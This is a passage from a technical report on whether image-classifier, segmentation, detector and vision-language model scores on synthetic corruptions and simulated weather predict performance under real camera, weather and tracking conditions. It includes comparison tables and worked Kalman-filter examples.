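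Taori and colleagues calculated the effective robustness of the classifiers with special training or extra data, both under synthetic corruptions and on ImageNetV2, and then correlated the two. For the average over many corruptions, the correlation was 0.24, so effective robustness to corruptions explained about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05.

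Two versions of ResNet-50 in their results show that a large gain on synthetic corruptions could come with little gain in robustness on real photographs. The ordinary version classified 41.6% of the synthetically corrupted images correctly. A version trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network, scored 58.3%. But effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose only from −0.8 to −0.1 points.

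These figures are averages over many corruptions. Taori and colleagues also give correlations for individual corruptions, including Gaussian noise. They repeated the comparison on other collections, including ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in a variety of scenes, and a collection of single frames from videos. In a stricter version of the video test, a classifier gets credit only if it is right on a frame and on all similar frames near it, up to 20.

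| Synthetic corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Groups of similar frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −0.01 | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Brightness | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Fog | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.59 |
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Robustness to Gaussian noise did not predict effective robustness on the two collections of new photographs. Robustness to blur and brightness changes predicted it somewhat better. The correlations also depend on software details. The correlation between brightness and ImageNetV2 was 0.34, but it was 0.56 with the publicly released, JPEG-compressed copies of the corrupted images.

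Scores on synthetic noise predicted results on video much better, especially for groups of similar frames. One likely reason is that the comparison included many adversarially trained classifiers. In earlier tests by Rusak and colleagues, an adversarially trained network was as accurate in noise as an ordinary one but failed almost completely in synthetic fog. Because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, this counts as high effective robustness to noise and very low effective robustness to fog. If the predictions of adversarially trained classifiers also stay consistent across video frames, these classifiers would produce both the high correlation for noise and the negative one for fog.

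However, steady answers did not make these classifiers more accurate. On the groups of frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged 4.3 points above the line but 8.5 points below the ordinary network. An engineer who chose them for their effective robustness would have ended up with more errors.

A correlation also does not mean that training on a corruption will help. Taori and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on one corruption each, and those trained on brightness or blur had no substantial effective robustness on the new photographs. Training on Gaussian noise lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 73.0%, and accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell by about as much as expected from that drop.

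On frames from YouTube videos, the noise-trained network gained 4.0 points. But training on grey images, which has nothing to do with noise, also helped on those frames, and the classes in that collection do not match ImageNet's well. Taori and colleagues did not find the same benefit across the other collections.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several of the natural shifts, but it did not always work. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes of image had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.2.

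### The objection to ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 tests models on newly collected photographs that are not especially dark, noisy or blurred. Resistance to sensor noise should not help much with these images, so the near-zero correlation is weak evidence against noise testing. But it does count against using an average synthetic score as a general measure of robustness, as many researchers had done.

Almost every classifier in Taori and colleagues' list is within about two points of the line on ImageNetV2, so there was also little variation for any test to predict. Average accuracy on the synthetic corruptions, by contrast, runs from 18% to 72%. Even a method that made a classifier much more resistant to real noise could hardly have stood out in this comparison.

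Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021, with an earlier version in 2020), using a different kind of natural shift. They found that DeepAugment, which they introduced in the paper, improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, their new collection of paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes.

Taori and colleagues confirmed this when they added ImageNet-R to their comparison. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on the artistic images. The correlation between synthetic and natural robustness was 0.76 among classifiers trained with methods other than adversarial training, but only 0.35 among all classifiers with special training or extra data. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

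Training on synthetic distortions can therefore prepare a classifier for some changes that software did not produce. But a painting of a dog differs from a photograph in texture and style, so success on ImageNet-R is no better evidence about how a classifier handles noisy cameras than failure on ImageNetV2. Testing how it handles them requires photographs in which only the lighting or the camera has changed.

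### Photographing images again under controlled conditions

Baek and colleagues built such a test, ImageNet-ES, by displaying existing photographs on a large screen in a dark room and taking new pictures of them. Each new picture keeps the original's label, and the scene stays the same while the camera settings change. They used 2,000 photographs from 200 classes, switched two ceiling lamps on or off, and varied the shutter speed, the aperture (the size of the lens opening) and the ISO setting (how much the camera amplifies the signal). This gave 202,000 pictures, 64,000 for testing and 138,000 for validation. Each set used 1,000 of the originals, but the validation set covered more camera settings.

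Across the test set's 27 combinations of manual settings, the highest ISO amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest, the slowest shutter speed admits 250 times as much light as the fastest, and the widest aperture admits about 10 times as much as the narrowest. The brightest combination is therefore about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, and some pictures are almost entirely black or white. An average over all the settings mixes the effects of real sensor noise with those of severe under- and overexposure, so it can't show how noise alone affects a classifier's accuracy.

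Baek and colleagues used the collection to test whether training on synthetic distortions helps with real ones. They took a ResNet-50 and trained it further on the originals of the validation pictures, with or without synthetic distortions. In other versions, they replaced half of these training images with pictures taken by the camera, leaving out those too distorted to recognise. The table gives the accuracy in percent on test images from the same 200 classes:

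| Further training | Original images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With DeepAugment, AugMix and colour changes | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half camera pictures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half camera pictures, plus the synthetic distortions | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Training on synthetic distortions raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not raise it on the camera pictures in ImageNet-ES. An engineer relying on ImageNet-C would have expected an improvement that did not occur. Training on camera pictures raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and by 0.8 on ImageNet-C.

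However, this experiment used only about 1,000 original photographs for the further training, so the synthetic methods had little data. The camera pictures used for training also came from the same room, screen and camera as the test pictures, so part of their benefit may come from that shared setup.

An off-the-shelf ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from the start did much better, averaging 61.4% on ImageNet-ES across the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary version. Baek and colleagues list a larger pretraining dataset for it, which could explain some of the gain, but Taori and colleagues describe the DeepAugment networks as trained on ImageNet alone.

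### From screens to prints

A screen gives off its own light, so room lamps affect it less than they would a real object. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using prints or real objects instead.

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) followed their own suggestion in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, which introduced a second collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse. It contains 192,000 pictures of prints of 1,000 photographs, taken under six lighting conditions. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a paper on vision-language models, describes the prints as a more realistic test under room lighting. Averaged over 12 classifiers and all manual settings, accuracy was 21.4% on the prints, compared with 65.6% on the screen pictures.

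Five of these classifiers also appear in Taori and colleagues' list, so their synthetic scores can be compared with their scores on the camera pictures. The figures are accuracy in percent, averaged over many corruptions or over the manual camera settings:

| Classifier | Original images | Synthetic corruptions | Screen pictures | Pictures of prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 41.6 | 50.4 | 12.0 |
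| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2 | 43.8 | 58.3 | 14.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 14.2 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 53.3 | 66.3 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 58.3 | 61.4 | 23.6 |

The synthetic scores rank the five classifiers in the same order as the pictures of prints do, and in nearly the same order as the screen pictures. Accuracy on the original images predicts these rankings less well, because it places the last classifier in the table fourth out of five. The synthetic scores' result here is more encouraging than their result on ImageNetV2, as one would expect if synthetic corruptions are more like poor image quality than like a new collection of photographs.

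Five classifiers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two groups may have used different trained copies of the EfficientNets. The synthetic scores are averages across corruptions, so the agreement doesn't show whether Gaussian noise alone would predict accuracy on the photographs. The synthetic scores also didn't predict how far accuracy would drop. ResNet-152 scored 47.8% on the synthetic corruptions, 54.3% on the screen pictures and 14.2% on the prints.

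### How much depends on the print

How researchers photograph an image can affect the result as much as the conditions they mean to test. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) reprinted 20 images from ImageNet-ES Diverse in a small and a large size. They photographed each print in a wide view and zoomed in, under five levels of light. With automatic exposure, average accuracy across 12 classifiers was 53.9% for small prints in the wide view and 87.6% for large prints zoomed in. On the dataset's released photographs of the same 20 images, it was 28.4%.

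Their results for single classifiers show that the benefit of synthetic training also depends on the print. These are the accuracies in percent with automatic exposure:

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, same 20 images | 11.7 | 26.0 | 9.0 |
| Small print, wide view | 20.0 | 64.3 | 33.7 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 30.0 | 61.0 | 49.0 |
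| Large print, wide view | 70.0 | 71.0 | 86.3 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 71.3 | 71.7 | 84.7 |

Synthetic training more than tripled ResNet-50's accuracy on small prints in the wide view, a gain of 44 percentage points. It made almost no difference on large prints, where ResNet-152 was more accurate than the specially trained network. With only 20 images, each one accounts for five percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the 44-point gain is less likely to be.

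Yuan and colleagues observed that the small prints lost fine detail and that the released pictures were darker and blurrier than their own. Synthetic corruptions such as blur and pixelation also remove fine detail, so synthetic training may have helped because the pictures had a similar fault. That would fit Mintun and colleagues' finding that training helps most when it resembles the test. If synthetic training did help for this reason, some of the agreement between synthetic scores and ImageNet-ES Diverse comes from how the prints were made and photographed, not from the lighting and camera settings that the collection was designed to test.

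A conclusion about cameras also differed between the original pictures and the new versions. Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES Diverse to test Lens, a method that takes several exposures and keeps the one the classifier is most confident about. On the released pictures of the 20 images, Lens raised average accuracy from 28.4% with automatic exposure to 49.0%. In all four new versions, automatic exposure did slightly better than Lens. Yuan and colleagues could not identify the cause, because the prints, lamps, cameras and exposure measurements all differed between the two studies.

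They also photographed four real objects (scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars), each under three kinds of lighting. With automatic exposure, the ordinary ResNet-50 recognised the object in six of the 12 cases, ResNet-152 in seven, and the ResNet-50 with synthetic training in eight. Differences of one or two cases are too small to show which classifier is better, so researchers would need to test many more real objects to learn whether the advantage on small prints carries over to real objects.

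## Do synthetic scores predict performance in real rain, fog, snow and darkness?

Researchers have filmed streets in real rain, snow, fog and darkness, so they can compare a model's score on synthetic weather with its score on this footage. In a 2025 comparison of camera models, the average score over 15 synthetic corruptions predicted scores in real conditions fairly well, but the scores on synthetic fog and brightness did not. In a 2026 comparison of video models, synthetic weather scores predicted scores in real conditions well, but so did accuracy on undamaged videos. Neither comparison includes a separate result for Gaussian noise.

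### How to score a segmentation model

The 2025 comparison used segmentation models, which give every pixel of an image a label such as road, car or pedestrian. The share of correctly labelled pixels is a poor measure of such a model's performance. If pedestrians cover 1% of an image, a model that misses every pedestrian can still label 99% of the pixels correctly.

Researchers therefore calculate the intersection over union (IoU) for each class:

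$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{correct pixels}}{\text{correct pixels} + \text{false pixels} + \text{missed pixels}}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels, and the model labels 900 pixels as pedestrian, 800 of them correctly. The model has 800 correct pixels, 100 false ones and 200 missed ones, so its IoU is 800/1,100, or 73%. A model that misses the pedestrian completely scores zero. Mean IoU averages the IoU over all classes, so pedestrians count as much as the road.

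### Synthetic corruptions and real streets

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in and around Germany. They tested each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, all at severity level 3 of 5, and on the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC), which contains real images of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

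The paper doesn't state how many models it compared, but its list for Cityscapes has 26 combinations of a segmentation method and a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image). These date from 2015 to 2023, so the results don't cover later models.

The table gives the correlations between the two sets of scores. The last column is a rough 95% interval, calculated for this report as if the 26 models were independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models are closely related (six, for example, are different sizes of one design).

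| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Models' scores on synthetic snow explain about 75% of the variation in their scores on real snow, while scores on synthetic fog explain 12% of the variation in scores on real fog. With so few models, the results for fog and night are compatible with no relationship.

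The low correlation for night is unsurprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter. Real night scenes are dark, with more sensor noise and glare from headlights. The fog corruption also differs from real fog, because the software adds it without accounting for distance.

Synthetic frost predicted real fog better than synthetic fog did, which is harder to explain. The frost corruption lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that this may affect models much as fog does. But the two intervals overlap, so the difference could also be due to chance. An engineer who wanted to predict performance in fog would have had no reason to choose frost before seeing the real results.

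Agnihotri and colleagues also found that each model's worst score among the 15 corruptions correlated with its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did. They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones and that researchers need not photograph real conditions, though they note that the match is poor for some corruptions.

That conclusion can apply only to the ranking of models. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower on ACDC than on the synthetic images, the correlation would be 1, but the synthetic scores would badly overstate performance on real streets. The experiment also used only one severity level, so it did not test whether a degradation curve has the right shape. Agnihotri and colleagues chose level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, and they left other levels to future research.

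### Better models do better on both tests

The correlations are between raw scores, which, unlike effective robustness, do not correct for a network's general quality. A network from 2023 will usually beat one from 2015 on clear images, synthetic snow and real snow.

A simple calculation shows how much of the correlation this could explain. Suppose a model's score on clear images is $c$, and that it loses $u$ points under synthetic corruption and $v$ points in real weather. If $c$, $u$ and $v$ are unrelated, and $u$ and $v$ vary equally between models, the correlation between the two scores is

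$$r = \frac{\operatorname{var}(c)}{\operatorname{var}(c) + \operatorname{var}(u)}.$$

If the standard deviation across models is 7 points for clear-weather scores and 4 points for the losses, the correlation is 49/(49 + 16), or about 0.75. That is almost exactly the reported correlation, although in this example a model's loss under synthetic corruption is unrelated to its loss in real weather.

The numbers 7 and 4 are invented, so the example shows only that general quality could produce such a correlation. Knowing how well clear-weather scores predict the ACDC scores would help settle the question, but Agnihotri and colleagues do not report this. The objection is more plausible because a larger benchmark, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), reports a strong positive correlation between segmentation models' performance on ordinary images and their worst score under synthetic corruption.

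The correlation is 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. Differences in general model quality don't easily explain this gap, since better models should have an advantage in both. Synthetic snow may affect models much as real snow does. Or the real fog images may have been so easy that good and bad models scored about the same, which would lower the correlation for any test.

### Gaussian noise alone

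Agnihotri and colleagues tested every model separately on Gaussian noise, one of the 15 corruptions, but they report individual correlations with real weather only for snow, fog, frost and brightness. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* repeats the ACDC comparison for the average, brightness, snow and fog, and also gives no figure for Gaussian noise.

The average correlates with the ACDC scores at 0.76, but some of its components predict performance in real weather poorly, so it doesn't show whether Gaussian noise is a good predictor. Researchers could find out easily, because the images and most of the models are publicly available. They could correlate the Gaussian noise scores with the scores in each real condition, then check whether adding them improves on predictions from clear-weather scores alone.

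### Object detectors

Work on object detection has relied more heavily on synthetic images. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to three image datasets used to test detectors, including Cityscapes. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that the study measured how detectors responded to different severities of synthetic corruption but did not compare the results with real weather.

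The detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* covers 61 detectors, again with synthetic corruptions only, but it compares two kinds. The 15 ImageNet-C corruptions treat a photograph as flat, while a second group of "3D" corruptions uses depth estimates, so fog can thicken with distance and blur can differ between near and far objects.

Across the detectors, average scores on the two groups of corruptions were very strongly correlated, so the benchmark's developers suggest that anyone comparing detectors can usually skip the slower 3D versions. They make an exception for anyone studying the few 3D corruptions under which the detectors failed almost completely, including fog and two kinds of motion blur. A tester who skipped the 3D versions might still choose the better detector without learning that it cannot cope with depth-dependent fog.

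### Lidar in simulated and real weather

Many automated vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures how long their reflections take to return. It uses these times to build a three-dimensional cloud of points.

Fog weakens a lidar signal more than a camera image because the laser light must cross the fog twice. In the earlier example, a pedestrian 50 metres away kept 22% of their contrast in a camera image. If the same fog weakens laser light equally, only $e^{-2 \times 0.03 \times 50}$, or 5%, of the usual reflection returns. The droplets also reflect some of the light, which creates false points close to the sensor. Adding Gaussian noise to each point's position reproduces neither effect, because it moves points without removing or adding any.

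The best-known synthetic tests in this area are KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, which Dong, Kang and colleagues built in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023). The tests apply 27 types of corruption to camera and lidar recordings (*Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions*, 2025).

Some researchers now test on both synthetic and real weather. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses the rain, fog and sunlight corruptions of KITTI-C and 442 real recordings from DENSE, a collection from northern Europe in which fog limits visibility to 20–100 metres. To learn whether the synthetic results predict the real ones, researchers would have to run both tests on many detectors, as Agnihotri and colleagues did for segmentation.

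Most recent comparisons measure whether *training* on simulated weather helps in real weather, which is only indirect evidence about testing. Training on simulated fog should help if the simulation reproduces what makes real fog difficult, but training can also fail for other reasons.

The results for fog in camera images are discouraging. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained only on synthetic fog did slightly worse in real fog than a detector trained on clear images. The researchers repeated the test with a second set of synthetic fog images to check whether their own fog software was to blame, but those detectors did not convincingly beat the clear-weather detector either. In tests on synthetic fog, mixing several fog densities let them use 25% less training data without much loss of performance, but that result would not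 have predicted the failure in real fog. They suggest that errors in the software's depth estimates may be partly responsible for the failure.

Simulated snow for lidar has done better. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) tested detectors on real snow scans recorded in Canada. Each detector trained on 2,000 real snow scans plus either 2,000 clear scans or 2,000 clear scans with simulated snow added. Adding it improved detection for every class of object, so the simulation must have captured something useful about real snow.

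In *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) combined a neural network with physical rules for how weather weakens the laser signal. They report that detectors trained on the simulated data did about as well as those trained on real data.

Developers of such tools often advise against relying on simulation alone. *WILD SAM* (2026) combines simulated and real recordings because detectors trained only on simulations do not learn the full complexity of real weather. *FogDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated camera and lidar recordings at three fog densities, warns users to check any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

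Real recordings can also mislead, because a snowy set may contain fewer cars than a clear one, or cars that are farther away, and these differences would change a detector's score for reasons unrelated to snow. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) focuses on separating the effects of weather on lidar detection from these factors.

### Current models on driving videos

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for current models. They tested vision-language models on videos with synthetic and real degradation. Each video comes with three multiple-choice questions of increasing difficulty. A typical question is whether the car carrying the camera stopped for a red light.

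The synthetic set has 32,523 questions. Software added rain, snow, darkness or fog to driving videos. It added eight other corruptions, such as a wet lens or motion blur, to videos of daily life. The real set has 1,716 questions about 572 driving videos, nearly all recorded in rain, snow, fog or darkness. The 12 corruptions don't include Gaussian noise, so these results concern synthetic weather and averages over several corruptions.

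He and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of models can reverse between the two sets. Their clearest examples involve Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 model. The table gives accuracy in percent. The clean column covers the whole synthetic set, including the daily-life videos, before the software damaged them.

| Model | Clean videos | Synthetic weather | Real conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 83.2 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
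| InternVL3.5 (38B) | 82.5 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (32B) | 82.1 | 66.1 | 79.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 (8B) | 79.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (8B) | 76.9 | 61.4 | 76.0 |

Gemma 4 scored 3.4 to 7.0 points higher than the larger Cosmos model in each of the four kinds of synthetic weather, but 5.2 to 7.4 points lower in each of the four real conditions. An engineer who chose between them by their synthetic scores would have picked the model that scored lower in all four real conditions.

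The order of the models could have reversed even if the synthetic weather had been perfectly realistic. The two sets contain different scenes and questions, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and Cosmos may be better at the questions in the real set. The clean scores support this explanation, because Gemma 4, InternVL3.5 and MiniCPM-V also beat the Cosmos model of similar size on undamaged videos.

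These reversals are also exceptions. He and colleagues tested 23 models on both sets, and their published scores are detailed enough to calculate correlations like those for ACDC. The last column shows how well the clean scores predict the same real results:

| Real condition | Correlation with the matching synthetic weather | Correlation with clean videos |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Snow | 0.86 | 0.88 |
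| Night | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Fog | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| All real videos | 0.86 | 0.88 |

(The last row uses the average of the four kinds of synthetic weather.)

Scores in synthetic fog predict scores in real fog much better here than they did for segmentation. But in every row, accuracy on clean videos predicts the real score slightly better than the synthetic weather score does. Among models with the same clean accuracy, the correlation between the synthetic weather score and the real score is about zero. The correlations are therefore high because models that do better on clean videos also tend to do better in both synthetic and real weather. This may also explain the ACDC result.

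With only 23 models, this calculation could have missed a true correlation of up to about 0.4 among equally accurate models. The synthetic corruptions also lowered each model's accuracy by a similar amount, between 7.8 and 11.4 points, so there was little difference in robustness to detect. The result might differ for models with the same clean accuracy but very different resistance to bad weather.

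The synthetic scores did not predict which real conditions would be hardest. The 23 models' average accuracy ranged only from 61% to 66% across the four kinds of synthetic weather. In real conditions, it was 69% in rain and snow, 72% at night and 80% in fog. Accuracy may have been highest in fog because the questions about those videos were easier. The real videos have no clear-weather versions, so nobody can calculate how much the real weather lowered accuracy.

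He and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the synthetic set. Its accuracy on real footage rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, with gains in all four conditions. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the type of question rather than with the corruptions, because the training included both.

Longer training with a high learning rate, which makes larger changes to the model at each step, can raise accuracy on synthetic test videos while lowering it on real ones. Extending the training from half a pass through the data to two passes raised synthetic accuracy from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered real accuracy from 77.8% to 75.0%. Two passes with a much lower learning rate gave almost the same synthetic accuracy, 87.3%, but a real accuracy of 81.8%, almost seven points higher. A team that trains a model on synthetic weather therefore cannot rely on tests in the same kind of weather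 to choose the best version.

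## How do object trackers respond to injected noise and to bursts of error?

A tracker follows objects through a series of frames, so an error in one frame can affect its output in many later ones. A tracker can therefore cope well with errors scattered at random but fail constantly when the same number arrive in bursts. In four noise tests published between 2018 and 2026, researchers either injected errors independently of one another or applied a corruption throughout the video. None of the researchers directly checked whether injected errors have the same effect as a real detector's errors.

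### How tracking by detection works

In tracking by detection, a detector finds the objects in each frame and a tracker links the detections over time. For each object, the tracker keeps a track, which contains an identity number and an estimate of the object's position and usually its speed. In every frame, the tracker goes through four steps:

1. It predicts where each object should be now.
2. It matches the new detections to the predictions, usually by distance or by how much the boxes overlap.
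3. It updates each matched track with its new detection.
4. It starts tracks for unmatched detections and deletes any track that has gone without a match for too many frames.

Tracking results depend heavily on the detector. *Beyond the Survey* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight trackers with eight detectors on pedestrian videos. With the same detections, the trackers performed almost equally well, and SORT, a simple tracker from 2016 that uses only box positions, often matched much newer ones. Better detectors improved the results by more than 10%, while better matching methods improved them by less than 5%.

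### What one large error does to a Kalman filter

Most trackers of this kind use a Kalman filter for the prediction and update steps. In its simplest form, the filter estimates one position and predicts that the object will stay where it is. It stores the estimate $\hat{x}$ and a variance $P$, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. When a measurement $z$ with noise variance $R$ arrives, the filter calculates

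$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + K\,(z - \hat{x}).$$

The gain $K$ is the share of the distance to the measurement that the estimate moves. A gain near 1 makes the estimate jump to each new measurement, and a gain near 0 makes it almost ignore them. After the update, the variance falls to $(1-K)P$. Before the next frame, the filter adds a fixed amount $Q$ to allow for movement of the object. (Full trackers apply the same equations to the position, size and speed of a box, with matrices in place of single numbers.)

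Suppose the measurement noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the object typically moves $0.36\sigma$ between frames. The gain then settles at 0.3. If one erroneous measurement lands $10\sigma$ from the estimate, the estimate moves $3\sigma$ in the wrong direction. Even if all later measurements are perfect, each update removes only 30% of the remaining error. The error falls to $2.1\sigma$, $1.5\sigma$ and then $1.0\sigma$, so it takes three frames to return to the size of ordinary noise. In a filter that also estimates speed, the bad measurement also corrupts the speed estimate, which pushes the next predictions further off.

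The gain depends only on $P$ and $R$, so a measurement $10\sigma$ away gets the same weight as one $1\sigma$ away. With Gaussian noise and linear motion, no method has a smaller average squared error than the Kalman filter. Gaussian noise also practically never produces a $10\sigma$ error, so the filter doesn't need a special rule for one. With heavy-tailed noise, the filter is still the best *linear* method, but methods that give less weight to distant measurements can do much better.

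### When a gate rejects the real target

Trackers usually protect against outliers with a gate, a limit on how far a measurement may lie from the prediction. In the example, the difference between measurement and prediction has a variance of $P + R = 1.43\sigma^2$, or a standard deviation of $1.2\sigma$. A gate at three standard deviations rejects everything beyond $3.6\sigma$, including the $10\sigma$ outlier. With Gaussian noise, it would reject only 0.3% of correct measurements.

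But one frame is not enough to distinguish a wrong measurement from a real change in the object's position. If the video skips several frames or something knocks the camera, the target can appear $10\sigma$ away and stay there. The gate then rejects the correct measurements. The filter's uncertainty grows by $Q$ with each rejection, which widens the gate, but it takes 76 rejected measurements to reach $10\sigma$. At 30 frames a second this is about two and a half seconds, and most trackers would have deleted the track by then.

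Developers can widen the gate faster. *TrackFish3D*, a 2026 system for following fish in three dimensions, increases its distance limit by 15% of the original value for every missed frame and deletes a track after more than 15 missed frames. After 15, the limit is 3.25 times its original value, and in a dense school the system can match the track to a neighbouring fish. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) warn in *GSLAMOT* that matching by distance or overlap can fail when objects move fast or detections contain errors. Their tracker for cars therefore also compares the arrangement of neighbouring objects and the shape of the lidar points inside each box.

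### Radar glint and Student-t filters

Radar engineers have long dealt with an error called glint. It is heavy-tailed, meaning that most measurements are good but a few are far off. An aircraft reflects radar waves from many places, such as its nose, wings and engines, and these reflections interfere with one another. As the aircraft turns, the combined reflection seems to come from a shifting point, which sometimes lies beyond the edges of the aircraft.

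As a simple model of glint, suppose 90% of measurements have errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and 10% have errors ten times as large. The overall variance is $0.9\sigma^2 + 0.1 \times 100\sigma^2 = 10.9\sigma^2$. An engineer using a Kalman filter can set $R$ to the variance of the ordinary errors or to the overall variance. For the slowly moving object above, the formulas give these typical (root-mean-square) errors:

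| Filter | Gain | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with no glint present | 0.30 | $0.55\sigma$ |
| Kalman filter set for ordinary errors, with glint | 0.30 | $1.43\sigma$ |
| Kalman filter set for the overall variance, with glint | 0.10 | $1.06\sigma$ |
| Ideal filter that skips every glint measurement | about 0.3 | about $0.57\sigma$ |

Raising $R$ helps, but it makes the filter respond slowly to good measurements as well as bad ones. The ideal filter has about half the error because it treats good and bad measurements differently. Real filters don't have these labels, but a large distance from the prediction is a useful clue that a measurement is bad.

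Filters based on the Student-t distribution use this clue. The Student-t distribution has a bell shape like the normal distribution, but with heavier tails. Its density at an error $r$ is proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{r^2}{\nu R}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2},$$

where $R$ now sets the width of the curve and a smaller $\nu$ makes the tails heavier. In a simple version of the filter, the engineer keeps the Kalman equations but replaces $R$ for each measurement with

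$$R_{\text{eff}} = R\,\frac{\nu + r^2/R}{\nu + 1},$$

where $r$ is the measurement's distance from the prediction. With $\nu = 3$, a measurement $1\sigma$ away keeps its normal variance. One that is $10\sigma$ away gets about 26 times that variance, and the gain falls from 0.3 to 0.016. The next table shows how far each filter moves its estimate:

| Distance of the measurement | Kalman filter | Kalman filter with a gate | Student-t filter |
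|---|---|---|---|
| $1\sigma$ | $0.30\sigma$ | $0.30\sigma$ | $0.30\sigma$ |
| $3\sigma$ | $0.90\sigma$ | $0.90\sigma$ | $0.38\sigma$ |
| $5\sigma$ | $1.50\sigma$ | 0 | $0.29\sigma$ |
| $10\sigma$ | $3.00\sigma$ | 0 | $0.16\sigma$ |

The Student-t filter has no sharp cut-off, so it never ignores a measurement completely, but it is still slow to follow a real jump. If the target moves $10\sigma$ and all later measurements are exact, the ordinary Kalman filter covers half the distance in two updates, while this Student-t filter needs 12.

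A test with only Gaussian noise cannot show the Student-t filter's advantage, because a correctly tuned Kalman filter is already the best possible method under such noise. An engineer who used that test to choose a filter would pick the Kalman filter, whatever the radar's real errors looked like.

### When errors persist from frame to frame

Even normally distributed errors can make a filter's estimates less accurate if they persist from frame to frame. Independent errors partly cancel over several frames. For a stationary object, the filter with a gain of 0.3 reduces independent noise of size $\sigma$ to a typical error of $0.42\sigma$. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, the typical error is $0.88\sigma$, about twice as large.

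Nagy, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *RobMOT*, measured the errors of five real lidar detectors on KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, by comparing each detected car's position with its true position. The errors looked Gaussian for all five detectors. Yet small shifts in the detected boxes made parked cars seem to move, and when another vehicle hid one of these cars, the Kalman filter kept predicting the false movement. At an estimated speed of 0.5 metres per second, for example, a parked car's predicted position would drift one metre in two seconds.

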